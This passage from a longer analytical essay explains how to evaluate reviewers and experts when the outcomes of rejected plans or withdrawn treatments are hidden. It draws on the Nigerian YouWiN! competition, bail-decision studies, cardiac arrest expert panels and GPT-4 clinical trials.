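Another way to score a plan is to check its forecasts. Many World Bank plans forecast an economic rate of return, and evaluators estimate the return again when the project closes. A study of over 2,800 projects appraised between 1960 and 2019 compared the two figures and classed about 60% of the projects as prone to optimism. This measure depends less on how the plan words its objectives, but it doesn't separate careless forecasts from unlucky ones. Bad luck can also lower both the return at closing and the project's rating, which partly explains why the study found that optimistic projects were less likely to be rated satisfactory.

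Statistical models are a useful benchmark for human judgments. *Predicting World Bank project outcome ratings* (Geli, Kraay and Nobakht, 2014) describes models that used only characteristics visible early in a project. They predicted final ratings better than the assessments bank staff made of their own projects during implementation, even though the staff could see how the work was going.

Independent reviewers might do better than these staff, who were judging projects they were responsible for and may have found it awkward to admit trouble. The staff were also rating projects already under way rather than reviewing plans in advance. But a reviewer can seem perceptive just by knowing which kinds of projects tend to fail. Bulman and colleagues found that ratings were higher in countries with faster growth and better policies, and for managers whose other projects had gone well. Someone who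 knew those facts could make fairly good predictions without reading the plan. To measure what a reviewer learns from the plan, researchers would have to check how much adding the reviewer's verdict improves a prediction based on the country and the manager alone.

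## Business plans in Nigeria and the fate of rejected plans

A development bank's ratings cover only the projects it approved, so they can't show how many good plans its reviewers turned down. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 plans and approves 40, of which 10 fail. To keep the sums simple, we can call a plan flawed if it fails or would have failed. Nobody carries out the other 60 plans, so the number of them that would have succeeded, x, could be anything from 0 to 60. Both of the reviewer's rates depend on it:

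hit rate = (60 − x) / (70 − x)

false-alarm rate = x / (30 + x)

| Rejected plans that would have succeeded | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 0% | 3.19 |
| 20 | 80% | 40% | 1.09 |
| 45 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 60 | 0% | 67% | −2.12 |

The top and bottom d′ values use the small-sample correction from the first section. The same record of 40 approved plans, 10 of which failed, could belong to an excellent reviewer or to one who does far worse than chance. The reviewer does no better or worse than chance if 45 of the rejected plans would have succeeded, because that is a 75% success rate, the same as for the approved plans.

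Reading more plans does not narrow this range. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example with unlimited records. Outcomes are visible for only a quarter of cases, and half of those outcomes are positive. A predictor that always predicts a positive outcome and one that always predicts a negative outcome have the same error rate on the visible cases, 50%. But if every hidden outcome is negative, the first is wrong in 87.5% of all cases and the second in 12.5%. If every hidden outcome is positive, the figures swap.

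### A competition that followed the losers

An entrepreneur who loses a business plan competition can still start the business. McKenzie and Sansone, in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, used this fact to test the judges of YouWiN!, a Nigerian competition for people aged 40 or younger. It attracted 23,844 applications in its first year. A basic first-round scoring picked 6,000 applicants for a four-day training course, and 4,517 of them then submitted full business plans.

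Twenty judges with local business experience scored the plans out of 100 without seeing the applicants' names, typically spending 30 to 45 minutes on each plan. The organisers chose 2,400 semi-finalists and gave 1,200 of them grants averaging almost $50,000. They picked 480 of the winners by score and drew the other 720 by lot from the remaining semi-finalists.

Three years after the applications, interviewers obtained data on 1,051 winners and 1,077 non-winners, about 85% of those they looked for. Among the non-winners, higher scores were associated with a slightly lower chance of still being in business and slightly fewer employees, lower sales and lower profits, but none of these relationships was statistically significant. A score ten points higher was associated with an estimated chance of survival 0.2 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 points lower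 to 3 points higher.

Among the winners, scores were unrelated to survival, sales and profits but predicted employment, with about one extra worker for every 12 points. However, higher-scoring winners also received larger grants, and the link with employment was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for grant size. The judges' mark for "ability to manage", one of the ten that made up the score, predicted better results on all four measures among non-winners but on none of them among winners.

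McKenzie and Sansone compared the judges with simple statistical models and with machine-learning models that searched 566 possible predictors for patterns. They fitted each model to 80% of the firms and tested it on the rest. The table shows how often each approach correctly predicted which of 216 non-winners would be running a business.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Predict that everyone will be in business | 58.8% |
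| Judges' scores | 58.8% |
| Age | 63.0% |
| Raven test (puzzles that measure abstract reasoning) | 67.1% |
| Simple model from a study in Ghana | 67.1% |
| Machine learning (three methods) | 60.2% to 66.2% |

The judges' scores predicted survival no better than assuming that every business would survive. A single puzzle test did as well as any model, although the researchers gave it after the awards and assumed that people would have scored the same before them. No method predicted well. Even the best explained no more than about 15% of the variation in employment, sales and profits among the test firms.

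The judges were only a little better at identifying the most successful firms. The tenth of firms with the best predictions based on the judges' scores included 13% to 16% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth, compared with about 10% for a random pick. Most models' picks included around 20%, and one machine-learning method's picks included 42% of the largest employers among the winners. Each figure is based on about 20 firms, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

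### What the prize money did

Three years on, 93.6% of the winners were running a business, compared with 58.4% of the non-winners. Most of this gap probably came from the grants, which kept firms alive. The organisers had drawn 60% of the winners by lot, and scores did not predict survival within either group. Pooling the two groups would therefore make the judges look more skilled than they probably were. If we treat losing as a flag and having no business as the sign of a flawed plan, the competition flagged 87% of the flawed plans and 39% of the sound ones, for a d′ of about 1.4.

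Acting on a good warning made reviewers at the development banks look worse, but here the money helps approved plans succeed, which makes approval look wise whatever the reviewer knew. Any institution that gives approved plans money, staff or advice will have this problem if it compares them with the plans it rejected.

A loser's results also don't show whether the submitted plan would have worked, because the plan described what the entrepreneur would do with the grant and the interviewers recorded what the entrepreneur did without it. For semi-finalists who weren't among the top scorers, a lottery decided who got the grant. The 720 winners' results show how plans turned out with funding, and comparing them with the results of the draw's losers shows what difference the grant made. An earlier analysis by McKenzie found that winning the draw raised survival, sales, profits and employment.

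The draw also lets us test whether the judges gave higher scores to the applicants whom a grant would help most, which a funder may care about more than success itself. The judges had not been asked to do this, and after three years the benefit of a grant did not depend on the applicant's score.

### What a correlation near zero shows

A low correlation between judges' scores and results does not prove that the judges are useless, because the outcomes or the pool of plans can also lower it. Luck weakens the link between a plan's quality and its result. If the judges' scores correlate at 0.6 with quality, and quality correlates at 0.5 with results, the scores will correlate with results at only 0.3.

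Screening lowers the figure further, because plans that have already passed a selection resemble one another. Statisticians call this restricted range. If scores and results correlate at *r* among all applicants, and screening by those scores shrinks their spread to a fraction *u* of what it was, then in the standard linear model

correlation after screening = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Keeping only the top quarter reduces the spread of normally distributed scores to about 49% of the original. The correlation of 0.3 then falls to 0.15, so scores from quite perceptive judges would explain about 2% of the variation in results.

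The Nigerian data probably show restricted range. About 5.5% of young Nigerians have a university education, compared with 64% of the people invited to the training course. Among those who then submitted plans, education no longer helped to predict success. McKenzie and Sansone suggest that this is because the earlier rounds had already selected heavily for education.

Even allowing for these two effects, the judges' scores were weak predictors at best. With over 1,000 non-winners, a correlation of 0.15 would have been easy to detect. The published figures for employment imply a correlation between about −0.07 and 0.06. Even if the first round had selected on exactly the qualities the judges scored, the upper figure would correspond to only about 0.12 among all applicants. The Raven test predicted the same noisy outcomes with some success, though the comparison slightly favors the test because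 nobody had used it to screen applicants.

The formula assumes that scores are equally informative across the range, but judges may be better at recognising hopeless plans than at ranking decent ones. McKenzie and Sansone checked for this in a sample that included plans with scores as low as 3, and found that the relationship between scores and results was no stronger among low-scoring plans. They could not test the judges on the thousands of applicants who had dropped out or failed in the first round.

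Inconsistent marking is another possible cause. A second team rescored 204 plans, and its average score was within 0.4 points of the original, but two teams can have the same average and still disagree about every plan. In the Ghanaian study that supplied the simple model, experts' scores did have some predictive power. The Nigerian result is therefore strong evidence against using these scores to rank plans that have already passed screening, but much weaker evidence about expert review in general.

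### Strict and lenient judges in New York

An entrepreneur whose business plan is rejected can still try it, but many other kinds of rejection prevent the outcome altogether. In New York City, judges decide whether to release defendants before trial based on predictions of whether they would fail to appear in court (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). A jailed defendant cannot skip the hearing, so nobody learns whether the detention was necessary. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the same obstacle for AI systems that advise people, because the data come from the decisions that the system is supposed to improve.

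In 2017 Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial way around this in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Some judges release more defendants than others, so a lenient judge's records contain outcomes for people whom a strict judge would have jailed. Their method, called contraction, uses those records to compare a statistical model with the strict judge. Applied to plans, it works like this:

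1. Find a lenient and a strict reviewer who receive similar plans, ideally because an office assigns the plans at random.
2. Take the plans that the lenient reviewer approved. All of their outcomes are known.
3. Have the model rank those plans by their risk of failure.
4. Remove the riskiest until the share approved matches the strict reviewer's.
5. Count the failures among the plans that remain, and compare them with the failures among the plans that the strict reviewer approved.

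Suppose each reviewer receives 100 plans. The lenient one approves 80, of which 20 fail, and the strict one approves 60, of which 12 fail. The model removes the 20 riskiest of the lenient reviewer's 80 plans, and 8 of the remaining 60 fail. Removing 20 at random would have left about 15 failures, so the strict reviewer did better than chance but worse than the model. With only 100 plans each, luck alone would typically shift the four-failure gap between the strict reviewer and the model by about four, so a real comparison needs many more plans per reviewer.

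*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used bail cases to study whether machine learning could improve on judges' decisions. Chen, Li and Mao write in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2025) that this line of work found that algorithms could outperform some judges. Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics (Courthouse News, *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*).

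Contraction depends on several assumptions. If the office sends its hardest plans to its strictest reviewer, the comparison is unfair. The outcome must also depend only on whether someone approved the plan, not on who approved it. This is plausible for bail but doubtful for plans, because one reviewer may insist on changes before approving and another may not.

The method also starts from the plans that the most lenient reviewer approved. The model can reject more of them, but it can't restore any of the 20 that the reviewer turned down, even if it would have ranked some of those as safe. The eight failures therefore reflect the reviewer's screening as well as the model's. If the reviewer noticed warning signs missing from the records, the model gets some of the credit for catching them.

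### Narrowing the range with a lenient colleague

The same two caseloads also put bounds on the strict reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate, without any model. From the strict reviewer's records alone, anywhere from 0 to 40 of the 40 rejected plans could be sound. But the lenient reviewer's 100 plans include 60 known successes, 20 known failures and 20 unknowns, so between 60 and 80 of them would succeed. If the strict reviewer's plans are equally good, between 60 and 80 of those are sound too. The strict reviewer approved 48 sound plans, so between 12 and 32 of the rejected plans are sound.

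| Records used | Strict reviewer's hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reviewer's only | 0% to 77% | 0% to 45% |
| Both reviewers' | 40% to 70% | 20% to 40% |

The reviewer's d′ now lies between 0 and 1.37. The range is still wide, but if we ignore sampling error, the reviewer does no worse than chance. A more lenient colleague would narrow the range further.

Chen and colleagues work out limits of this kind for any number of decision-makers and for cases with recorded characteristics. They also show that getting a single figure instead of a range requires that, among plans that look the same on paper, the unrecorded features that make a plan more likely to succeed are unrelated to how much the reviewers differ in approving it. They call the assumptions for an exact answer overly strong. This seems right for plan review, because strict and lenient reviewers probably agree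 about obviously good plans and disagree about doubtful ones.

Even the most lenient reviewer would reject some plans. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) note that the usual statistical corrections require every case to have some chance of approval. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose that when experts consistently reject a type of case, researchers should record the experts' prediction as the outcome. This may be reasonable for training a model, and a panel that guesses missing outcomes follows similar logic. But using those recorded outcomes to score the same experts is circular, because every unanimous rejection is then marked correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may agree because they share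 misconceptions or biases.

### Comparisons that hold whatever the hidden outcomes

Work from 2026 shows that we can sometimes tell which of two reviewers is better without knowing how good either one is. For example, the reviewer from the start of this section approved 40 of 100 plans, and a checklist disagrees with that reviewer on 11 of the 100. The checklist rejects eight plans that the reviewer approved, six of which failed, and approves three that the reviewer rejected. Even if all three would have failed, the checklist is right on six of the 11 plans and the reviewer on five.

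On the eight plans with known outcomes, the checklist makes two errors and the reviewer makes six. In the worst case for the checklist, the other three plans would all have failed, which adds three errors. The checklist therefore makes at least one fewer error in total, whatever would have happened to the rejected plans. This difference isn't visible from the separate ranges of possible errors, which are 10 to 70 for the reviewer and 6 to 66 for the checklist, because they overlap almost completely.

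*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) builds a formal test on this idea. It compares two prediction models under every possible set of missing outcomes, using the same set for both. If one model does better every time, collecting more outcomes can't change the choice.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, go further and search for a better rule. They assume that the existing rule was right about every case whose outcome is missing, which makes it as hard as possible to beat. If another rule beats it under that assumption, it would do so under any other. To pass their test, the new rule must be more accurate for each of two groups of people without widening the gap between the groups' approval rates. The approach needs some known successes and known failures for every recorded type of case, so it too doesn't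 help with plans that everyone rejects.

When the comparison is inconclusive, a researcher can assume a limit on how much the hidden cases differ from the observed ones. Mansouri applies the limit to the odds of each outcome. In the opening example, the approved plans succeeded at odds of three to one. If the odds for the 60 rejected plans differ from that by at most a factor of two, then between 36 and 51 of them would have succeeded, and the reviewer's d′ lies between −0.43 and 0.43.

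The apparent precision comes mostly from the limit. If we assume that rejected plans can't be much worse than approved ones, we also assume that the reviewer can't be very skilled. The assumption is more useful when the records describe the plans in detail, because it then restricts only what the reviewer could have learned from information missing from the records.

### Approving some doubtful plans at random

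The most direct way to learn about rejected plans is to carry some of them out. The institution approves a few plans, chosen at random, from those its reviewers would turn down. Because these plans are chosen without regard to merit, they represent the rest.

In the opening example, the institution might draw 12 of the 60 rejected plans. If four succeed, the best estimate is that 20 of the 60 would have succeeded, which gives the reviewer a hit rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 40% and a d′ of 1.09. With so few plans, the true number could be anywhere from about 8 to 37, and d′ from about 0.4 to 1.8. Twelve plans can show that the reviewer has some skill, but not how much. Checking some rejected plans also gives reviewers a reason not to reject every doubtful plan, which is safe if nobody checks rejections.

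The draw can give some plans a better chance than others. An institution could approve one in three borderline plans and one in ten that look worse, then count each result three or ten times, respectively, to compensate. Choosing which results to collect can save a lot of effort. Mansouri hid the known repayment records of some loans and then revealed about 16% of them. Revealing the records that mattered most for the estimate removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty caused by the hidden records, compared with 16% for a random selection. Those loans had already ended, however, whereas someone has to fund a rejected plan and wait for the result.

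The loss from choosing plans at random depends on how much worse they are than the plans they displace. In the opening example, eight of the 12 fail. In Nigeria, the 720 grants drawn by lot came to roughly $35 million, but the organisers were going to spend that money anyway. The loss was only whatever more the next-highest scorers would have achieved with it, which was probably small because the scores predicted so little.

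*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) analyses how long it is worth accepting expected losses to learn the success rate. In one example, a success gains 0.2 and a failure loses 0.8, so approval yields a net gain on average only if more than 80% of cases succeed. While the success rate is still uncertain, it can be worth approving cases that look somewhat worse than that, because each result improves later decisions. The best policy is therefore lenient at first and stricter as evidence accumulates. The decision-maker may eventually stop approving these below-threshold cases for good, unless future gains count as much as present ones, in which case it is always worth approving a few.

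This reasoning works only when later successes can make up for a failure, which isn't true of a plan that could poison a town's water supply. Suppose one in 100 rejected plans would cause a disaster that does as much harm as 10,000 good plans do good. Approving 12 of them at random would, on average, do enough harm to cancel out 1,200 good plans, and could at most reveal that the reviewer wrongly rejected 60. The people who drink the water would bear this risk so that the institution could grade a reviewer. There is also an 89% chance that none of the 12 causes a disaster, in which case the institution would probably conclude that its reviewers were too cautious and start approving more plans of the same kind.

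An institution can still hold a lottery among the rejected plans whose failure it could tolerate and undo. If 15 of the 60 rejected plans were too dangerous to try, the lottery would draw from the other 45, and the reviewer's score would cover 85 plans instead of 100, leaving out the 15 rejections that mattered most.

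## Doctors' panels as the answer key

When doctors expect a comatose patient not to recover and withdraw life support, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the forecast was right. This is the selective labels problem again. Nobody can collect the missing outcomes here, because a hospital cannot randomly choose which patients stay on life support just to grade its doctors' forecasts. Some researchers have therefore asked panels of experts what would have happened. Medical researchers also use panels to grade treatment plans, because several different plans may be reasonable for the same patient.

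### What would have happened to 1,431 patients

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 2,391 people who were comatose after doctors had restarted their hearts. Of these, 620 woke up and left hospital alive, and 340 became brain-dead or were still unresponsive when they left. The other 1,431 died before anyone could tell whether they would wake. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because they expected a poor recovery. The rest died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and doctors may have held back some treatments.

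The researchers recruited 38 experts and showed them these cases in one-hour video calls, in groups of three or four. The experts saw the case history, brain scans and recordings of brain activity, and could ask for more details. Each then estimated privately how likely the patient would have been to wake up and leave hospital alive if life support had continued. They chose from seven answers, from no chance to more than 50%. The reviews took 1,032 hours of expert time, or about 40 minutes per case.

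In 48% of cases, the experts disagreed about whether the chance was below 1%. They all put it below 1% in 36% of cases and at 1% or more in the other 16%. In about one case in five, their estimates were at least three categories apart, such as "no chance" and "5% to 10%".

To turn these estimates into an answer key, a researcher has to decide how large a chance of recovery counts and how many experts must agree that a patient had it. The table shows the share of the 1,431 patients who would count as having had a chance.

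| Chance of recovery | At least one expert saw it | Every expert saw it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 64% | 16% |
| 5% or more | 31% | 5% |
| 10% or more | 14% | 1% |

If the flaw is giving up on someone who might have recovered, the same estimates can put its rate at 1% of cases or at 64%. Averaging the experts' estimates avoids choosing between the columns, but Elmer and colleagues warn that an average may be meaningless if the experts reason in fundamentally different ways. They suggest the most and least hopeful estimates might serve as a range.

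The researchers also checked the experts. When experts unknowingly reviewed 34 cases again at least a year later, their typical answer did not change. The researchers also slipped in 30 patients who had recovered, and no expert gave any of them a chance of recovery of 25% or less. That is reassuring about obvious recoveries, but nearly all the estimates that matter here are low, and a test using only recovered patients can't show whether a 1% estimate should have been 10%. The experts also knew that the patients in the main review had died, which may have made them more pessimistic.

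### Two scores for one set of predictions

In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used these estimates to score computer models that predict recovery. Their version of the data has 2,497 patients, 1,068 with known outcomes and 1,429 without. They scored the models against the actual outcomes where these were known and against the average expert estimate where they were not, and kept the two results separate.

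For patients with known outcomes, they used two measures. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who recovered above one who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for recovery, 0 for no recovery), so lower is better. For the other patients, they took the average gap between the model's probability and the experts'.

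| Model | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderately fitted to the experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strongly fitted to the experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The three models are equally good by AUROC. On average, the first model's predictions for the uncertain patients differ from the experts' by 41 percentage points, while the third model's differ by only five because it gives almost everyone a low chance of recovery. Among the patients with known outcomes, 68% recovered, so predicting 68% for each of them would give a Brier score of 0.218, and predicting 50% would give 0.25. The third model agrees best with the experts, but its Brier score for these patients is worse than both.

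The second and third models also gave extra weight to patients known to have done badly, which caused part of that deterioration. A different type of model, trained without the extra weight, showed a milder version of the same trade-off. Adding the experts' average estimates to its training narrowed its gap with the experts from 0.405 to 0.164 but worsened its Brier score from 0.120 to 0.173.

We can't tell from this whether the experts were wrong. The models used only nine facts about each patient, such as age and heart rhythm, while the experts had seen the scans. Two patients may look alike on those nine facts even though a scan shows that one of them has severe brain damage. The experts would then be right to be more pessimistic about that patient than the models were. But the data are also consistent with the experts being too pessimistic.

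Agreeing with this panel is also easy without any insight. Shen and colleagues trained one model as if none of the uncertain patients could have recovered. The gap between its estimates and the experts' was 0.140, smaller than the 0.164 gap for the same type of model trained on the experts' own estimates. Most of the experts' estimates were close to zero, so a doctor who called every case hopeless would also agree closely with the panel.

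### A rubric for plans with several right answers

Panels can also list what a good plan should contain. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, used such a panel to test whether an AI model helps doctors decide on treatment. Their example is a two-centimetre lump found by chance in a patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may be best for a patient who is unlikely to come back, a later one for a patient whose clinic will follow up reliably, and repeated scans for someone with a short life expectancy.

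The researchers wrote five cases based on real patients. For each case, a panel of two generalists, two specialists and a member of the research team used a Delphi process to agree on a scoring rubric, commenting on successive drafts until they reached a consensus. Ninety-two doctors then had an hour to answer questions on as many cases as they could. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and the others 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

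One published case concerns a 72-year-old woman who has short spells of irregular heartbeat after gallbladder surgery. The rubric gives two of its 23 points for recommending a blood thinner to prevent a stroke, and two for mentioning the patient's preferences. Most of the other points are for checklist items, such as a thyroid test or a stroke-risk score. One doctor decided against the blood thinner because the surgery was recent and the spells were short, and arranged a heart monitor and a visit to a cardiologist instead. That answer scored eight points. Recommending the blood thinner would have added only two more, so the low score came mainly from what the doctor left out.

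This kind of rubric rewards coverage more than judgment. Longer answers scored higher, and adjusting for length cut GPT-4's benefit to 3.7 points, though some doctors presumably wrote more because they had thought of more. The graders also did not deduct points for mistakes. In the samples that Goh and colleagues published, one GPT-4 answer refers to the woman's stage 2 kidney disease, which is not in the case, but it also suggests apixaban, a blood thinner that earns full marks for that question. A single doctor, rating possible harm separately, found potential for severe harm in 7.7% of responses from the GPT-4 group and 7.5% of those from the other group, so the higher scores did not come with safer plans.

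In an earlier trial with 50 doctors, some of the same researchers found that GPT-4 helped little with diagnosis. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) lists scoring among the possible reasons the two trials differed.

Pairs of graders applied the rubrics consistently (κ = 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But five other experts might have written different rubrics, and Goh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated theirs outside the study. This problem grows as scores approach the maximum. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview reached a median of 86% on the same five cases, covering far more of the panel's points than the doctors did. If a later system raised an important point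 that the panel had missed, it would get no credit.

To score reviewers instead of planners, a researcher could give them a finished treatment plan and count how many of the panel's items they notice are missing from it. The researcher would also have to add some harmful steps to the plan and deduct points for false alarms, or reviewers could score well by asking for every test they can think of.

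### Credit for siding with the majority

The script concordance test, an exam format from medical education, scores students against a panel of experts who don't have to agree. A typical question describes a 63-year-old woman with weakness on her left side. The student is considering a stroke, then learns that she uses a vaginal oestrogen cream, and rates whether this makes a stroke more or less likely on a scale from −2 to +2. The experts answer the same question separately. Their most common answer earns full credit, and other answers earn partial credit according to how many experts chose them.

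*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) says the format suits ambiguous situations that ordinary exams measure badly. Scores rise with experience. On a radiation oncology test reanalysed in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018), qualified doctors in specialist training averaged 71 out of 100 and medical students 52, while random answers earned 36. But scores could rise either because doctors reason better as they train or because they come to think more like the panel.

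When credit depends on popularity, two opposite answers can both earn most of the marks. Suppose seven of 15 experts think a new finding makes a diagnosis more likely, five think the finding makes it less likely, and three think it makes no difference. The credits are 1, 5/7 (0.71) and 3/7 (0.43), even though at least eight of the experts are wrong if there is a correct answer. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, argue that this scoring method makes the key logically inconsistent. They also point out that studies have generally ignored how much scores would change with a different panel.

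Their most damaging finding was that someone who answered 0 ("no effect") to every question on one test would have outscored most of the people who took it. That test had a panel of only eight. Lubarsky and colleagues repeated the check on three tests with panels of 16 to 42 experts, and answering 0 throughout earned about 52 points each time. The average examinee earned 59 to 68 points, but on the radiation oncology test a student could have matched the class average by answering 0 to every question.

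Lubarsky and colleagues found that they could stop the trick from working on that test by removing most of the questions to which 0 was the panel's most common answer. However, those questions test whether a doctor can recognise irrelevant information. Doing the same in plan review would mean removing the harmless features from the test plans, and reviewers could then no longer earn credit for leaving those features alone.

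The format is still in use. *Pain Management in Older Adults* (2026) bases its key on the answers of 13 geriatricians and states that the scores measure agreement with expert opinion.

### How agreement misleads

Suppose a reviewer is right about 90% of plans and the panel is right about 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the only verdicts are "flawed" and "sound", the two agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

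agreement = 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78

The reviewer therefore scores 78%. Out of 100 plans, the reviewer disagrees with the key on 22 and is right on an average of 13.5 of those, but all 22 count as mistakes in the reviewer's score.

Shared mistakes instead raise this reviewer's agreement with the panel. If *s* is the share of plans that the reviewer and the panel both get wrong, their agreement is 0.75 + 2*s*. When their mistakes are unrelated, *s* is 0.015 and agreement is 78%. If the panel makes every mistake that the reviewer makes, *s* is 0.10 and agreement rises to 95%, although the reviewer is no more accurate than before.

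| Reviewer's accuracy | Reviewer's mistakes | Agreement with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | The same as the panel's | 100% |
| 90% | All shared by the panel | 95% |
| 90% | Unrelated to the panel's | 78% |
| 97% | Unrelated to the panel's | 83% |
| 100% | None | 85% |

In the table, the least accurate reviewer gets a perfect score, while the reviewer who is never wrong gets 85%. A reviewer with better judgment than the panel loses marks on the plans that the panel got wrong. This is a serious limitation if the reviewer, or the AI system that wrote the plan, may know more than the experts who made the key.

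If we know the panel's accuracy and the mistakes are unrelated, we can work backwards:

reviewer's accuracy = (agreement + panel's accuracy − 1) / (2 × panel's accuracy − 1)

An agreement of 0.78 gives an estimated accuracy of 0.63/0.70, or 0.90, which is correct. An agreement of 0.95 gives 1.14, which is impossible because accuracy can't exceed 1. So agreement well above the panel's own accuracy is a sign that the reviewer and the panel make some of the same mistakes.

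A larger panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. If five experts are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. With 15 experts, it is right 95% of the time. If they all learned the same wrong rule, adding members changes nothing. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) point out in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that the data alone can't show whether experts agree because they are right.

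Doctors seem likely to share mistakes about the heart patients. If they believe that a certain sign means no hope, they withdraw treatment from patients who have it. Those patients then die, which appears to confirm the belief. Elmer and colleagues acknowledge that their experts had developed their expertise without learning what would have happened if treatment had continued. Records from countries that forbid or avoid withdrawing life support could provide a partial check, although doctors there may treat apparently hopeless patients less intensively.

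A measured outcome is not always the better answer key. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-protection hotline where computer models predicted whether the authorities would later remove a child from home. The staff recognised some high-risk cases that such models missed, since a child can be in danger and need help without being removed. Judging the staff only by removals would count some of their good decisions as errors.

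The best evidence for a panel's ratings comes from later events. In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Criteria for Performing Carotid Endarterectomy*, Shekelle, Chassin and Park (1998) compared a panel's ratings with later randomised trials. The operation clears a narrowed artery in the neck to prevent strokes, but can itself cause one. The trials confirmed the ratings for 44 types of case and refuted none. Those cases covered almost 30% of the operations performed in 1981, so the ratings for the rest remained untested.

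### When experts' verdicts and forecasts disagree

In the method behind those carotid ratings, panelists make an overall judgment. *An audit tool for assessing the appropriateness of carotid endarterectomy*, by Kennedy, Quan and colleagues, describes a later panel that used a nine-point scale to classify operations as appropriate, uncertain or inappropriate. Such a rating combines a forecast of the surgery's results with a view of how much each result matters.

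In *Appropriateness of Care*, McClellan and Brook (1992) asked the eight doctors on a carotid surgery panel to estimate, for 45 types of case, the chances of stroke and other important outcomes with and without surgery. They used each doctor's estimates to calculate how appropriate surgery was in each type of case, then compared the results with that doctor's overall ratings. The correlation was positive and significant for only two of the eight doctors. Correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.45, so some doctors tended to give higher ratings to operations that looked worse by their own estimates.

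McClellan and Brook give two explanations for this. The doctors expected very ill patients to do badly with or without surgery, so they estimated little benefit from it. Clinical details also affected the overall ratings much more consistently than they affected the estimates.

The trials supported many of this method's overall ratings, and the doctors' estimates of stroke risk matched the observed rates well when McClellan and Brook compared common types of case with one another. The problem may come from subtracting one estimate from another to get the benefit of surgery. If a doctor puts the risk of stroke at 20% without surgery and 18% with it, the benefit is two points, and a small error in either number can erase or double it. A researcher who uses a panel's overall ratings as an answer key therefore can't assume that those ratings follow from the outcomes the panel expects.

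### Scoring facts and values separately

Seeing how a plan turns out can settle a disagreement about its effects, but not about how much each effect should count. Elmer and colleagues say their results do not show whether withdrawing treatment was appropriate, because a family can reasonably stop treatment while some chance of recovery remains. People who agree that a patient has a 1% chance of waking could still disagree about whether that chance justifies weeks of intensive care.

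For the factual part, reviewers can give probabilities, which researchers can score against what happens using the Brier score. This is a proper scoring rule, so reviewers get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecast for a treatment the patient did not receive can't be checked against that patient's outcome, so researchers need to compare the patient with similar patients who did receive it, ideally in a randomised trial.

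Researchers can state several possible sets of values and ask for a verdict under each. Matchar, Oddone and colleagues did something similar with a disputed fact in *Influence of projected complication rates on estimated appropriate use rates for carotid endarterectomy*. Their panel rated the operation under several stated complication rates, so a hospital could look up the verdict for its own rate.

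To see how this could work with values, suppose a blood thinner would prevent two strokes and cause three serious bleeds among 100 patients like the woman with the irregular heartbeat.

| How bad the patient considers a stroke | Strokes prevented, counted in bleeds | Bleeds caused | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as one bleed | 2 | 3 | Don't start |
| As bad as two bleeds | 4 | 3 | Start |
| As bad as four bleeds | 8 | 3 | Start |

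The rubric gave two points for "start" and none for "don't start", whatever the patient wanted. With this table as the key, a doctor who answered "don't start" for a patient in the first row would be right. A doctor who gave that answer for all three rows would either be inconsistent or believe that the drug causes more than four bleeds for every stroke it prevents, which is a factual claim that a trial could test.

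The same method would work for the clinic that wants to open in the evenings. Say it has as many working patients as retired ones, and the plan would shorten the wait by nine days for working patients and lengthen it by four for retired ones. If every day counts equally, the plan should be accepted. If a day's delay counts three times as much for a retired patient, perhaps because older people are more often seriously ill, the four extra days count as 12 and the plan should be rejected. A reviewer who gives both verdicts has understood the plan, whichever weighting the town council prefers.

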